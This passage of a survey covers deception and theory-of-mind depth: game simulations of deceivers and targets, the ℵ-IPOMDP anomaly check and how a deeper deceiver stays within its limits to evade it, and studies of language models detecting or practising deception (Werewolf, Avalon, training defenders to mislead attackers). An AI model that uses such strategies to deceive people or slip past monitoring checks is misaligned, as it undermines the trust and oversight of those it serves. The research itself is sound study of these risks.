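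At depth 3, a level-*k* sender tells the truth and a cognitive-hierarchy sender lies, even though they face the same receivers. In the whole population, including receivers as deep as the sender or deeper, 56% have depth 0 or 1 and believe what they hear, so a lie wins 56% of the time and the truth 44%. A depth-1 sender also lies, so the two extra levels don't improve the cognitive-hierarchy sender's win rate, and they lower the level-*k* sender's by 12 percentage points.

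At this average depth, no sender uses the double bluff. Every sender from depth 1 upwards expects most receivers to believe it, so it lies. The deepest senders would tell the truth only if the average exceeded about 1.7, and a depth-3 sender only if it exceeded about 2.7. Whether a sophisticated deceiver lies therefore depends on how many sophisticated targets it expects to meet.

The depth-3 sender would gain much more from knowing its receiver's depth than from another level of its own. If it could recognise each receiver's depth, it would lie to those of depth 0 and 1, tell the truth to those of depth 2, and win every time. Crawford's rational players have a related advantage. They know that some of their opponents are less than rational, and in several leading cases they exploit those opponents without being fooled themselves.

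### Learning an opponent's depth in repeated games

In their 2013 simulations, de Weerd and colleagues had agents of depths 0 to 4 play zero-sum games repeatedly against the same opponent, so that they could learn its depth. The simplest game was rock-paper-scissors. An agent of depth 0 keeps a tally of its opponent's moves, and if the opponent has mostly played paper, it plays scissors. An agent of depth 1 looks at its own record. If it has mostly played paper, it expects the opponent to answer with scissors, so it plays rock. An agent of depth 2 whose opponent has mostly played paper expects the opponent to predict scissors and play rock, so it plays paper.

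A deeper agent in these simulations makes a separate prediction at each order it is capable of and keeps a running confidence in each one. That confidence falls after a wrong prediction, and rises after a right one only if no simpler prediction was also right. The agent can therefore drop down to whatever depth suits its opponent, instead of assuming that the opponent is exactly one level shallower. Each agent also has a learning speed between 0 and 1, which is the weight it gives to the latest game compared with everything before it.

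The other main game, Limited Bidding, requires some planning. Both players have five tokens, numbered 1 to 5, and play one in each of five rounds, with the higher number winning the round. Players can use each token only once, so playing a high number early leaves them with weaker bids later. Scores run from −1 to 1 in both games. De Weerd and colleagues averaged the rock-paper-scissors scores over 500 trials of 20 games and the Limited Bidding scores over 50 trials of 50 games.

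| Depths | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | deeper agent ahead if its learning speed is above 0.1 | deeper agent ahead if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| 2 against 1 | deeper agent ahead, by slightly less | deeper agent ahead if its learning speed is above 0.12, with a score 0.13 lower on average than in the row above |
| 3 against 2 | small lead, which can turn into a loss against slow learners | score above 0.1 only against an opponent that never learns |
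| 4 against 3 | the faster learner wins | usually a tie |

The returns drop off after depth 2, which de Weerd and colleagues trace to the behaviour of the depth-2 opponent. Both agents start by playing at depth 0. As each finds that its first-order predictions are coming true, it moves to depth 1, and then to depth 2 by the same process. The depth-2 agent has no deeper model to move to, so when all its predictions fail, it loses confidence in them and goes back to playing at depth 0. When the depth-3 agent drops to depth 1 to exploit this, the depth-2 agent recognises what it is doing and returns to a higher depth. The depth-3 agent therefore has to keep adjusting to an opponent that keeps changing strategy.

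De Weerd and colleagues also tried a version with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, in case three moves were too few for deep reasoning to help. This helped the depth-3 agent against opponents that never learn, but its lead over a normal depth-2 opponent stayed small. In a second five-move version, two different moves beat each move, which reduced the advantage of depth in general. An agent that expects paper can then play either scissors or "lizard", so an opponent that correctly models its beliefs still can't be sure which it will play. A depth-2 agent that learned slowly now lost to a depth-1 opponent, and won on average only with a learning speed above 0.7.

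These results concern outguessing, which is only part of deception. The agents plan ahead within a game of Limited Bidding but not across games, so none would deliberately lose a game to plant a false belief and profit from it later.

The same group found a slightly higher limit in a negotiation game. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) placed three players on a board of 25 coloured tiles. A player moves to a neighbouring tile by handing in a chip of that tile's colour. A player earns 50 points for reaching the goal tile, loses 10 for each tile short of it, and earns 5 for each unused chip. Before anyone moves, two rivals each offer to swap chips with the third player, who accepts the better offer or refuses both. Each run lasted 1,001 games. The scores below are the average gains from trading in the last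 game across 5,000 runs.

When the board, chips and goals never changed, a depth-0 rival gained 14.8 points against another of depth 0, and a depth-1 rival gained 16.8. When all three changed from game to game, the depth-1 rival gained 22.0 points and the depth-0 rival gained nothing. A depth-0 agent learns which offers succeed on a given board, but there are 5^25 possible boards, so in practice it never sees the same one twice. It asks for all the chips because it knows nothing about how the third player will respond. A depth-1 agent can work out what the third player needs, even on an unfamiliar board.

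Depths 2 and 3 brought further gains in both settings, and depth 4 brought none. On the unchanging board, though, an agent gained nothing from going beyond depth 1 unless its rival also modelled others. When both rivals did, most of the benefit went to the third player, who did no modelling. Its gain on that board rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while two rivals of depth 2 gained 14.4 points each, slightly less than rivals of depth 0, because they outbid each other with more generous offers. All players can see the whole board and everyone's chips, so the gains come from better predictions and not from deceit.

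### A buyer who hides what it wants

For deception in the full sense, the deeper agent must gain by making the other believe something false. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* (Schulz, Alon and colleagues, 2023) presents a model of a buyer and a seller in which this happens. The journal version, *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), describes it in three stages. First, the buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, losing utility equal to the distance walked. Second, the seller, who knows both distances but not what the buyer likes, sees this choice and sets a price for each fruit. Third, the buyer has to buy one of them. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

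Buyers in the model have depth 0, 2 or 4 [ToM(−1), ToM(1) and ToM(3)], and sellers have depth 1 or 3 [ToM(0) and ToM(2)]. All of them maximise their own reward, whereas in some earlier work researchers rewarded agents directly for concealing their intentions.

The agents in the model choose with some randomness, but if we ignore this, we can calculate the effect of each level with a little arithmetic. Suppose the apple is 7 steps away and the orange is 3, and the seller initially thinks every value for the apple from 0 to 10 is equally likely.

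At **depth 0**, the buyer looks only at the fruit in front of it and takes the apple if it values apples at more than 7.

**Depth 1.** A seller who sees the buyer take the apple concludes that the buyer values apples at more than 7, and charges 7 for the next one. If the buyer takes the orange instead, the seller concludes that the buyer values apples at less than 7, and the apple price with the highest expected revenue is 4.25.

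**Depth 2.** Consider a buyer who values apples at 8 and oranges at 2. Taking the apple first earns 1 point, and buying another for 7 earns 1 more, for a total of 2. Taking the orange first loses 1 point but lowers the apple's price to 4.25, so buying the apple earns 3.75, for a total of 2.75. The buyer therefore takes the orange to look like a customer who doesn't care for apples. A buyer who values apples at 9 does better to take the apple, because the disguise would lose too many points. Taking the apple becomes the better choice when the buyer values apples at about 8.4.

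At **depth 3**, the seller knows that buyers who take the orange may value apples at anything up to 8.4. It raises the apple's price to 4.59 for buyers who previously took an orange and to 8.4 for those who took an apple.

**Depth 4.** Facing that seller, the buyer hides its taste for apples up to a value of about 8.9.

Averaged over all possible buyers, planning at depth 2 instead of depth 0 gains about 0.19 points against the depth-1 seller, and planning at depth 4 instead of depth 2 gains about 0.03 points against the depth-3 seller. The second gain is a seventh of the first because the depth-3 seller already expects most of the buyers who benefit from a disguise to use one. The few buyers who change their behaviour at depth 4 are those who give up the most to disguise themselves.

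Alon and colleagues describe the full model in terms of mutual information, which here measures how much the buyer's first choice reveals about its preferences. Deeper buyers reduce it by making choices that fit their tastes less closely. Suspicious sellers reinterpret those choices or disregard them. A choice that the seller disregards can't mislead it, so deception reduces the trust it needs to work.

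### Arms races and overshooting

In a population with enough deceivers and investigators, an extra level of depth helps one side only until the other side adds depth too. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) examines this with the Evolutionary Deception Game, a simulated society in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, at different levels of theory of mind. The levels formed a cycle in which investigators dominated deceivers only when they were one level above them. The announcement game has the same structure, since a receiver one level deeper than the sender always wins. Extra depth also affected deceivers differently from investigators, and which strategies came to dominate depended on population size and on how agents learned from each other.

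An agent that reasons one level deeper because it expects sophisticated opponents may still meet simple ones. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024) simulated this mismatch in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, using a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. They ran each pairing of agents with 20 random seeds.

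The simplest senders, of depth 0 [DoM(−1)], come in two kinds. One makes random offers whatever the receiver does. The other starts by offering nothing, then raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. A receiver of depth 1 [DoM(0)] can usually tell from the first offer which kind it faces. It accepts what it can get from the random sender, whose offers it cannot influence, and keeps rejecting the other sender's offers until they approach half the money.

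Up to depth 3, each added level of depth benefits the agent that has it. A sender of depth 2 [DoM(1)] poses as the random sender, as described earlier. It opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4, then offers the bare minimum, which the depth-1 receiver accepts. A receiver of depth 3 [DoM(2)] recognizes this trick and rejects low offers to appear more demanding than it is, which leads some senders to offer more.

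The depth-3 receiver does worse than the depth-1 receiver against depth-0 senders. When the sender really is random, the depth-3 receiver suspects a plot and needs five rounds on average to accept that there is none, compared with two for the depth-1 receiver. It loses little from this mistake. It loses more against a sender who starts by offering nothing and improves its offers only after a rejection, because the types it considers do not include such a sender. The offers are too low to fit a schemer pretending to be random, so the receiver decides that the sender really is random and that rejecting its offers is pointless. It accepts the low offers, so the sender never improves them and the receiver never discovers its mistake. The depth-1 receiver would have pushed the same sender up towards an even split.

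Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar process may contribute to paranoia, in which people read hostile intentions into harmless behaviour. If so, the problem would be overuse of theory of mind rather than a lack of it. In a further simulation, they made all the non-random players' choices much noisier. The depth-3 receiver then attributed the random offers to a well-meaning sender whose choices were noisy, so unpredictable behaviour alone was not enough to make it suspicious. The simulations show that such a mechanism is possible, but they involve no patients. Alon and colleagues propose experiments with human players next.

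Deep reasoners see plots that aren't there when they are too sure of their opponent's depth. They can avoid this overshooting by keeping simpler explanations in mind. The depth-3 receiver fails, as the depth-3 sender does in the announcement game, because the model lets it consider only opponents one level below itself, plus the random sender. The agents in the 2013 simulations of de Weerd and colleagues kept all their shallower predictions available, and they did about as well against opponents several levels below them as against opponents one level below.

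### When further depth stops paying

The simulations agree fairly well on where the returns to added depth fade. The clear gains end at depth 2 in the competitive games and at depth 3 in the negotiation game. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014), by the same group, also showed diminishing returns beyond depth 2 in a simulated market. Three of these results come from that group and use closely related agents, so they are less independent than they look. The hand calculation for the buyer and the seller also shows a sharp fall in returns after depth 2.

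The effort of deeper reasoning can limit depth, but reducing that effort would not be enough, by itself, to make very deep deceivers successful. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin model evolution among individuals who can deceive less sophisticated ones in some encounters, but whose greater sophistication lowers their fitness. Depth stops rising when another level would reduce fitness more than it helps. The simulated agents of de Weerd and colleagues face no penalty for depth, yet the benefit of added levels still shrinks. In *Theory of mind*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) reach a similar conclusion by measuring how well agents of different depths would fare under natural selection. They could explain limited depth without assuming that it has any biological drawback.

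Natural selection does not always favour perfect reasoning. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated a population playing the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum. Players who reason all the way back from the last move stop at once and give up the chance of a larger sum. Limited reasoning evolved and flourished in the simulation, provided that players sometimes made reasoning mistakes and that waiting could bring larger gains.

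Some features of a game make depth more valuable. Novelty has the largest effect in the numbers above, raising the advantage of depth 1 over depth 0 in the negotiation game from 2 points to 22. Monte, Robalino and Robson (2012), in *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"*, argue on theoretical grounds that theory of mind has a sharp advantage over simpler ways of learning when the strategic situation keeps changing. In a familiar setting, an agent can learn what works without understanding why it works. In an earlier version of their game, where two players made alternating offers on the same board, De Weerd and colleagues had found that higher orders of theory of mind brought no gain in negotiation scores. They attributed this partly to the many chances to learn by trial and error. But novelty mainly increases the value of the first level. Even when everything changed from game to game, depth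 4 brought no significant gain over depth 3.

The limit itself can change with the depth of the other players. On the unchanging board, an agent gained nothing from going beyond depth 1 against a depth-0 rival, but depths 2 and 3 helped once the rival modelled others too. In the announcement game, a double bluff is worthless against receivers who believe what they hear, but becomes the best move once most of them are suspicious. A deeper model also helps only if the opponent is predictable enough, and this condition failed when the depth-2 player of rock-paper-scissors kept switching strategy. A deceiver that meets mostly trusting targets therefore has little use for anything beyond depth 1, but would need depth 3 in a population that had learned to expect lies.

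## Why a shallower agent can be deceived, and how it can defend itself

In the announcement game, reasoning more deeply than the receiver helped the sender only when it had judged the receiver correctly. Alon and colleagues consider a deceiver that knows exactly how its target reasons. They argue that the target cannot work out what the deceiver is doing, but they give the target a way to notice that something is wrong.

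### The relative-depth argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent of depth *k* can represent only shallower agents. In the version of the interactive POMDP that Alon and colleagues use, its list of possible opponents contains only agents of depth *k*−1.
2. A deeper agent has a working model of the shallower one. If it also knows the target's goals and starting beliefs, it can run the target's belief updates for itself and predict the target's decisions.
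3. It can therefore compare its own possible actions by the beliefs they would produce in the target, and choose the ones that lead the target to act in its favour.
4. The target interprets those actions using a list of opponents that leaves out the real one, so it cannot trace its new beliefs to the deceiver's plan.

The last step follows from Bayes' rule. An explanation that starts with a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence, while the probabilities of the other explanations still add up to 1. The target can therefore become almost certain of something false. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) describes an extreme case, in which an agent with the wrong list of opponents gets stuck in an endless loop, wrongly believing that it is choosing the right actions for its task.

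### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues test the argument in the twelve-round ultimatum game described earlier. The sender offers a share of one unit of money, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and both players get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver has depth 1 [DoM(0)] and knows of three kinds of depth-0 sender. One makes each of the eleven possible offers equally often. The other two want money. One of them needs to keep more than 0.1 of the unit for a deal to be worth making, and the other needs to keep more than 0.5. Both search for the lowest offer the receiver will accept, raising their offers after a rejection.

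As before, the receiver does best to reject low offers from a money-seeking sender and accept any offer from a random one. Alon and colleagues count even these rejections as deception because each one misleads the sender about what the receiver would accept, though they put the sender's "false beliefs" in quotation marks.

The depth-2 sender [DoM(1)] therefore poses as a random one by opening with a fairly high offer and then cutting its offers sharply. The disguise works because a money-seeking depth-0 sender would be very unlikely to open so high. The low offers that follow don't in themselves make randomness less plausible, since a random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 five times in a row as to make any other particular series of five offers. On average, a deceiver with the lower threshold keeps 40% more than the receiver expects, and one with the higher threshold keeps 70% more. Once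 the offers have fallen, the receiver gets about 0.1 per round, whereas a truly random sender would give it 0.5 on average.

An agent can also disguise itself without behaving randomly. In a second simulation, two players play twelve rounds of one of two games, chosen at random. The row player may know which game it is, but the column player never does, and neither sees any payoffs until the end. Each number is the amount the column player pays the row player.

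| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose the row player knows it is in game 1. At depth 0 it treats all three columns as equally likely, so it plays the top row, which yields 2 points on average against 0.67 for the bottom row. A depth-1 column player infers from this that they are in game 1 and plays Middle, where it loses nothing. A depth-2 row player therefore opens with the bottom row, and the depth-1 column player infers that they are in game 2 and plays Left, which loses it 4 points. A depth-3 column player recognises the bluff and plays Right, which gains it 2 points whenever the row player chooses the bottom row. The depth-2 row player cannot represent an opponent that has understood its bluff, so it attributes these losses to noise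 in the other player's choices.

### How much follows from the definition

Alon and colleagues define deception by four conditions, which they call axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | In the ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive compatibility | Deceiving is worth at least as much to the deceiver as any other policy | Low offers that the receiver accepts leave more for the sender |
| Epistemic manipulation | For some part of the interaction, the target finds a false persona at least as likely as the true one | The receiver thinks the sender is random |
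| Behavioural causality | The false belief leads the target to choose worse than it would if it could see through the bluff | The receiver accepts offers that it could have pushed up |
| Cognitive dominance | The deceiver is deeper than the target, which stays unaware of the manipulation | The sender has depth 2 and the receiver depth 1 |

The third condition concerns regret, the difference between what the target earned and what it would have earned with enough depth to understand the deceiver. The target can't calculate this, so Alon and colleagues estimate it from the reward that the target expected under its false belief:

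estimated regret = actual reward − expected reward

A receiver that expects 0.5 from a random sender and gets 0.1 has an estimated regret of −0.4. Bad luck would also give a negative number, so the estimate is a warning sign, not proof of deception.

The fourth condition makes the deceiver's greater depth part of the definition of deception, so no simulation could find a deceiver that is shallower than its target or equally deep. The depth-1 Pavel who has learned Trofim's habit deliberately makes Trofim believe something false for his own benefit. But Trofim is suspicious and so has at least depth 2, so under these axioms Pavel has not deceived him.

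Alon and colleagues include the fourth condition, that the deceiver reasons more deeply than its target, because a deception lasts only while the target is unaware of it. But a target can be unaware for other reasons. For instance, it may have no way to check what the deceiver tells it, however deeply it reasons. The first three conditions would work as a definition without the fourth, and whether deceivers need greater depth would then be an open question.

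The simulations do support the other half of the relative-depth claim, that a deeper agent *can* exploit a shallower one, but only for unusually well-informed deceivers. The sender can reproduce the receiver's beliefs exactly and knows how random the receiver's choices are. A real deceiver would have to estimate both, and the second step of the argument weakens as those estimates get worse.

### The self-reference limit

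Alon and colleagues base the first step of the argument on logic. An agent that modelled someone deeper than itself would have to model itself from the other's point of view, which they say would break the logical rules on self-reference. They cite the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* for this.

Suppose Ann, a depth-1 agent, tries to build an exact model of Ben, a depth-2 agent. Ben's mind contains a model of Ann. To be accurate, that model must now include Ann's new model of Ben, which contains another model of Ann, and so on, so no finite stack of models can hold them all.

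*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, by Brandenburger and Keisler, turns self-reference of this kind into a paradox. An assumption here is a player's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes she thinks his assumption is wrong. If she does think it is wrong, then he has assumed something true about her, so she must also think it is right. If she doesn't, then he has assumed something false about her, so she must think it is wrong after all. Both cases are contradictory, so no one could consistently hold these beliefs. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that any model of beliefs of a certain kind must have a "hole", a statement that players can think about but cannot assume.

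However, neither Ann nor Bob is the deeper reasoner in this paradox. The theorem shows that no model of the relevant kind can contain every belief its players could describe, but it doesn't show that the beliefs missing from a shallow agent's model are the ones it would need to predict a deeper agent. That restriction comes from the hierarchy, which defines each agent by its models of agents on the level below.

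Other constructions do not need the hierarchy. In game theory, a player's beliefs have a "grain of truth" if they give some probability, however small, to what the other players will actually do. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that a Bayesian agent can have such beliefs even when its opponents are equally powerful Bayesian agents. The proof uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. Normally this would lead to contradiction, because a program could query the oracle about its own next move and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction by answering randomly in such cases.

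*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the result to a wide range of games, including ones whose rules the players don't know. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) seeks the same property for agents that are themselves part of the world they predict. None of this gives a practical defence, because "limit-computable" means that a program could approximate the answers by revising them until they settled, but could never be sure that they had. Still, the results show that an agent can, in principle, model others as capable as itself.

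### Predicting behaviour without modelling beliefs

A shallow agent can also ignore the other player's beliefs and model only its behaviour. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow for this with "subintentional" models such as finite state controllers, which follow fixed rules for moving between a small number of states. A two-state controller can imitate a sender that opens at 0.3 and then always offers 0.1.

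Suppose the depth-1 receiver had this controller on its list but thought it a million times less likely than the random sender. The random sender makes any given offer with probability 1/11, while the controller makes the predicted offer every time. Each correct prediction therefore multiplies the controller's odds by 11, and after six of them the controller is the more likely explanation. The receiver can identify the pattern this way without understanding the plan behind it.

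This would not be enough to get it a better deal. If the controller offers 0.1 whatever happens, the receiver should still accept. It needs to know whether the sender would offer more after a rejection. It can learn this only by rejecting some offers, or from the experience of other receivers that did. A receiver that is convinced its sender is random has no reason to experiment. Alon and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues (2021) in which agents learned from experience how to respond to deeper opponents, but point out that these agents could not tell when an opponent was deeper than they were, and so when they needed to learn something new.

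Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, offer a general test of whether an agent's model of its opponent is correct. The agent's beliefs only rank the types on its list against each other, so the top-ranked type may still describe the opponent poorly. The algorithm generates actions from the agent's current hypothesis, scores both these and the opponent's real actions, and estimates how likely a discrepancy that large would be if the hypothesis were correct. If the hypothesis keeps failing the test, the agent can build a new one or fall back on the strategy with the best worst-case result.

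The test doesn't involve nested beliefs, so an agent can apply it to an opponent of any depth. Its main drawback is that the agent only judges what the opponent happens to do, and doesn't try actions to see how the opponent reacts.

### The ℵ-IPOMDP defence

Alon and colleagues propose a defence called ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), which combines a test of this kind with a fallback policy. While the agent reasons about its opponent as usual, it also simulates 200 possible histories of the interaction for each type on its list and compares them with what has actually happened.

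In one check, the agent adds up its rewards so far and tests whether the total falls within the normal range for each type. Suppose this range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the simulated totals, and a receiver has accepted offers of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. After two rounds its total is 0.4. A random sender would give that little about 12% of the time, so the total is just within the range. After three rounds the total is 0.5. A random sender would give 0.5 or less only about 4% of the time, so the total is below the range and the random sender fails the check.

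The other check concerns the pattern of behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the agent compresses the series of offers with gzip, a common program for shrinking files, and does the same with the simulated series. A long run of identical offers shrinks much more than random offers usually do. In the row-and-column game, where a type's behaviour is expected to stay steady, the agent compares frequencies instead. An opponent fits a type if, for every action,

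|observed share − expected share| ≤ δ · expected share

where a smaller δ makes the check stricter.

Once a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the interaction. If no types remain, the agent concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops basing its choices on beliefs about the opponent. In the ultimatum game, it then rejects all further offers, so both players get nothing. The threat of this punishment is meant to deter deception. It works partly because greater depth lets the deceiver simulate the receiver and foresee the punishment, which gives the deceiver a reason to avoid it.

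This response makes the difference. The receiver could already explain any series of offers by assuming that the sender was random, but that assumption led it to accept everything. ℵ-IPOMDP adds the possibility that the sender is an unknown opponent worth resisting.

In the row-and-column game, the agent falls back on the row with the best worst-case result. In game 1, for example, a depth-3 column player turns a depth-2 row player's bluff against it. When the column player's choices fail the check, the row player switches to the top row, where it cannot lose anything. The column player's best response is Middle, and both score 0 from then on. An honest depth-0 player would also have chosen the top row, so the defence ends the row player's own attempt at deception too.

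### Gains, false alarms and adaptation

The defence made the ultimatum game less unequal. In the example Alon and colleagues show, it cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The receiver's earnings are a better guide to whether it benefited, and they were mixed. Alon and colleagues tried five levels of strictness for each check. Against the sender with the lower threshold, most combinations raised the receiver's average above 0.1 per round, and the best one doubled it. Against the sender with the higher threshold, only the most lenient combination helped. With all the others, punishment began so early that the receiver earned less than 0.1 and the sender also lost heavily, so some of the gain in equality came from making both players poorer.

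The check also punishes senders who really are random. With the most lenient settings, the probability of a false alarm was a little under one half, and with strict settings it rose to almost 1. This is partly a result of testing again and again. If the normal range for rewards leaves out the top and bottom 10% of simulated totals, up to a fifth of truly random senders will fall outside it in any given round. Over twelve rounds many more will do so at least once, and a single failure rules them out for good. (The check as tested even reacts to rewards that are too *high*, though Alon and colleagues note that it could ignore these.)

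A false alarm is expensive because the receiver then refuses money offered without conditions. Even with lenient settings, its average payoff against a random sender fell from 0.5 to about 0.4. On the most favourable figures, the defence gains the receiver about 0.1 per round against a low-threshold deceiver and costs it about 0.1 against a random sender, so it would need to meet such deceivers at least as often as random senders for the defence to pay. The receiver also can't find the ideal settings in advance. It can estimate the rate of false alarms from its models of ordinary senders, but it has no model of a deceiver to estimate how many it would miss.

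Harmless surprises can also set off the alarm, such as when the other player is more erratic than expected, has different preferences, or is unusually generous. Alon and colleagues suggest that an oversensitive alarm could produce behaviour resembling paranoia. Unlike the overshooting described earlier, this would not require the agent to reason too deeply about anyone.

A deceiver that knows about the check can adapt to it. In the simulations, the deeper sender predicts what the check will tolerate and stays within those limits while this is profitable. Alon and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues acknowledge that the defence gives deeper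 agents one more structure to manipulate. But staying within the limits costs the deceiver money, so the defence can reduce the profit from deception without exposing it. A deceiver whose behaviour looked ordinary throughout would escape the check altogether. In both games, the simulated deceivers were only one level deeper than their targets, and Alon and colleagues leave tests against deeper ones to future work.

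### Defences for language models

Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar check could compare a language model's output with what would be expected from the context, but they have not tried it. Conversation is harder to monitor than the ultimatum game, which has eleven possible offers and three known types of sender. Some researchers instead try to improve a language model's ability to infer what others believe and want.

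*A ToM Inspired Agenda for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that describes itself as a query and not a finished position, conjectures that better theory of mind would help defenders more than attackers, on the grounds that recognising hostile intent takes only pattern recognition, whereas manipulating someone also requires a deception that adapts and lasts. The evidence so far gives this little support. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) reports results from WOLF, a test in which language models play Werewolf, a game where hidden "werewolves" pose as ordinary villagers. The werewolves made deceptive statements on 31% of their turns, and the other players' overall accuracy in detecting deception was roughly 52%. These figures depend on the models' own reports of when they were being honest, and the 31% includes deceptive statements whether or not they succeeded.

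Training can improve detection. Saad and colleagues built a detector that plays Avalon, a similar game in which two of five players are secretly Evil. After each round, the detector writes down, for each other player, how the evidence would look if that player were Good and if they were Evil, how suspicious it is of them, and what they believe. For players under strong suspicion, it also considers what they want the detector to believe. This takes depth 2, and Saad and colleagues argue that effective detection must work at that depth because most human reasoning does.

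After training on 225 games, the best version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, named both Evil players and no one else in 18 of 25 new games, up from 12 before training. Claude Opus 5.5 also did so in 18 games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14. All the trained versions learned to write about nested beliefs, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that rather than from the rest of the training.

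The gain was less clear in 20 games played by people. The same detector identified exactly the right players in 35% of them, while the untrained model did so in 20% with the same prompt and 40% with a different one. However, every trained version was better than the untrained model at judging players round by round. Saad and colleagues have not tested the detector on deception outside Avalon.

A defender can also deceive the attacker. *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) sets up conversations in which an attacker knows, for instance, that Diana works in a company's Operations division and wants to find out her team. If the defender refuses to answer, the attacker learns that it is dealing with a defender and can try elsewhere. The defender therefore has to satisfy the attacker with a wrong answer. To be believable, the answer has to fit what the attacker already knows, which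 the defender must work out from the conversation.

Prompting a model to reason about the attacker's beliefs was not enough to fool the attacker reliably. In the hard scenarios, where the attacker had some prior knowledge, Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 34% of the time, GPT-5.4 27% and the smaller Qwen3-14B 13%. Xiao and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with a reward for correctly estimating what the attacker knew. This raised its success rate to 41%, even though the reward did not depend on fooling the attacker. Rewarding the model for both estimating the attacker's knowledge and fooling the attacker worked best, raising its success rate to eight percentage points above Gemini 3 Pro's.

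This defence has a false-alarm problem too. Xiao and colleagues assume that everyone who talks to the defender is an attacker, and treat telling attackers from honest users as a separate task. In practice, a defender that got this wrong would lie to a colleague with an honest question about Diana. The training also makes the model better at deceiving people, whoever ends up using it.

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues propose a defence that avoids deep recursion. They argue that explicit models of nested belief are too demanding at depth and cannot cover everything that people might say. Their system would instead record what an agent believes and on what evidence. A "cognitive firewall" would limit or block any change of belief that is based on weak evidence but strongly exploits the agent's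 vulnerabilities.

This approach seems well suited to one of their examples, an online auction in which a seller controls many of the bidders, because a buyer can ask whether the bids come from independent people without reconstructing the seller's reasoning. It looks less promising for another, in which a werewolf accuses a fellow werewolf to win the villagers' trust. The accusation is true, and helping to remove a werewolf is normally good evidence of being a villager. To discount that evidence, the villagers would have to consider that the accuser expected them to draw that conclusion, which is the kind of nested reasoning the firewall is meant to make unnecessary.

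## How deeply people reason about other minds

Estimates of how deeply people reason about other minds vary with the task, so experiments don't support a single typical depth, such as the 2 that Saad and colleagues assumed. In games where players gain by outguessing each other, most people act as if they had a depth of 1 or 2, and few go beyond 3. When adults answer questions about stories, they often seem to cope with four or more layers of nested belief. Under the relative-depth claim, a deceiver of depth 3 could fool most people if the games measure their depth correctly, but not if the story tests do.

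### Games played once

Economists usually estimate depth from people's first attempts at an unfamiliar game, before experience can replace reasoning. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game described earlier for a prize of 20 German marks per round. Some groups aimed for two-thirds of the average and others for half. The target of half lowers the guesses for depths 1, 2 and 3 to 25, 12.5 and about 6.

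In the first round, the average guess was 37 in the two-thirds groups (67 people) and 27 in the half groups (48 people). In each version, almost half of the guesses were close to the guesses expected at depth 1 or 2. Only 6–10% were at depth 3 or beyond, and nobody guessed 0.

People did not reason more deeply with practice. Their guesses fell over four rounds, but so did the average that they saw after each round and used as their next starting point. Nagel counted steps from that average and found that depth 2 remained the most common. A simpler rule fitted 73% of the changes: people who had guessed too high cut their next guess by a larger proportion, and people who had guessed too low cut it by a smaller one.

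Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data and to several other kinds of game. The average depth was 1.6 in the guessing games, and they recommend 1.5 as a working figure for games in general. Estimates varied widely between groups: 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.0 for one group of Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In another version of the game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate, although the margins of error were wide.

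In the announcement game, a depth-3 sender should double-bluff only if the population's average depth is above about 2.7. Of the groups just listed, only the portfolio managers, the Caltech students and the game theorists would be deep enough, and only if they reasoned as deeply about announcements as about numbers. They might not, because deception is more like a signalling game than the guessing game. In signalling games, players have to work out what someone's choice of signal reveals about that person. Camerer and colleagues mention unpublished data in which the average depth in these games fell below 1. They suggest that interpreting a signal takes up working memory, which would leave less for further steps of reasoning.

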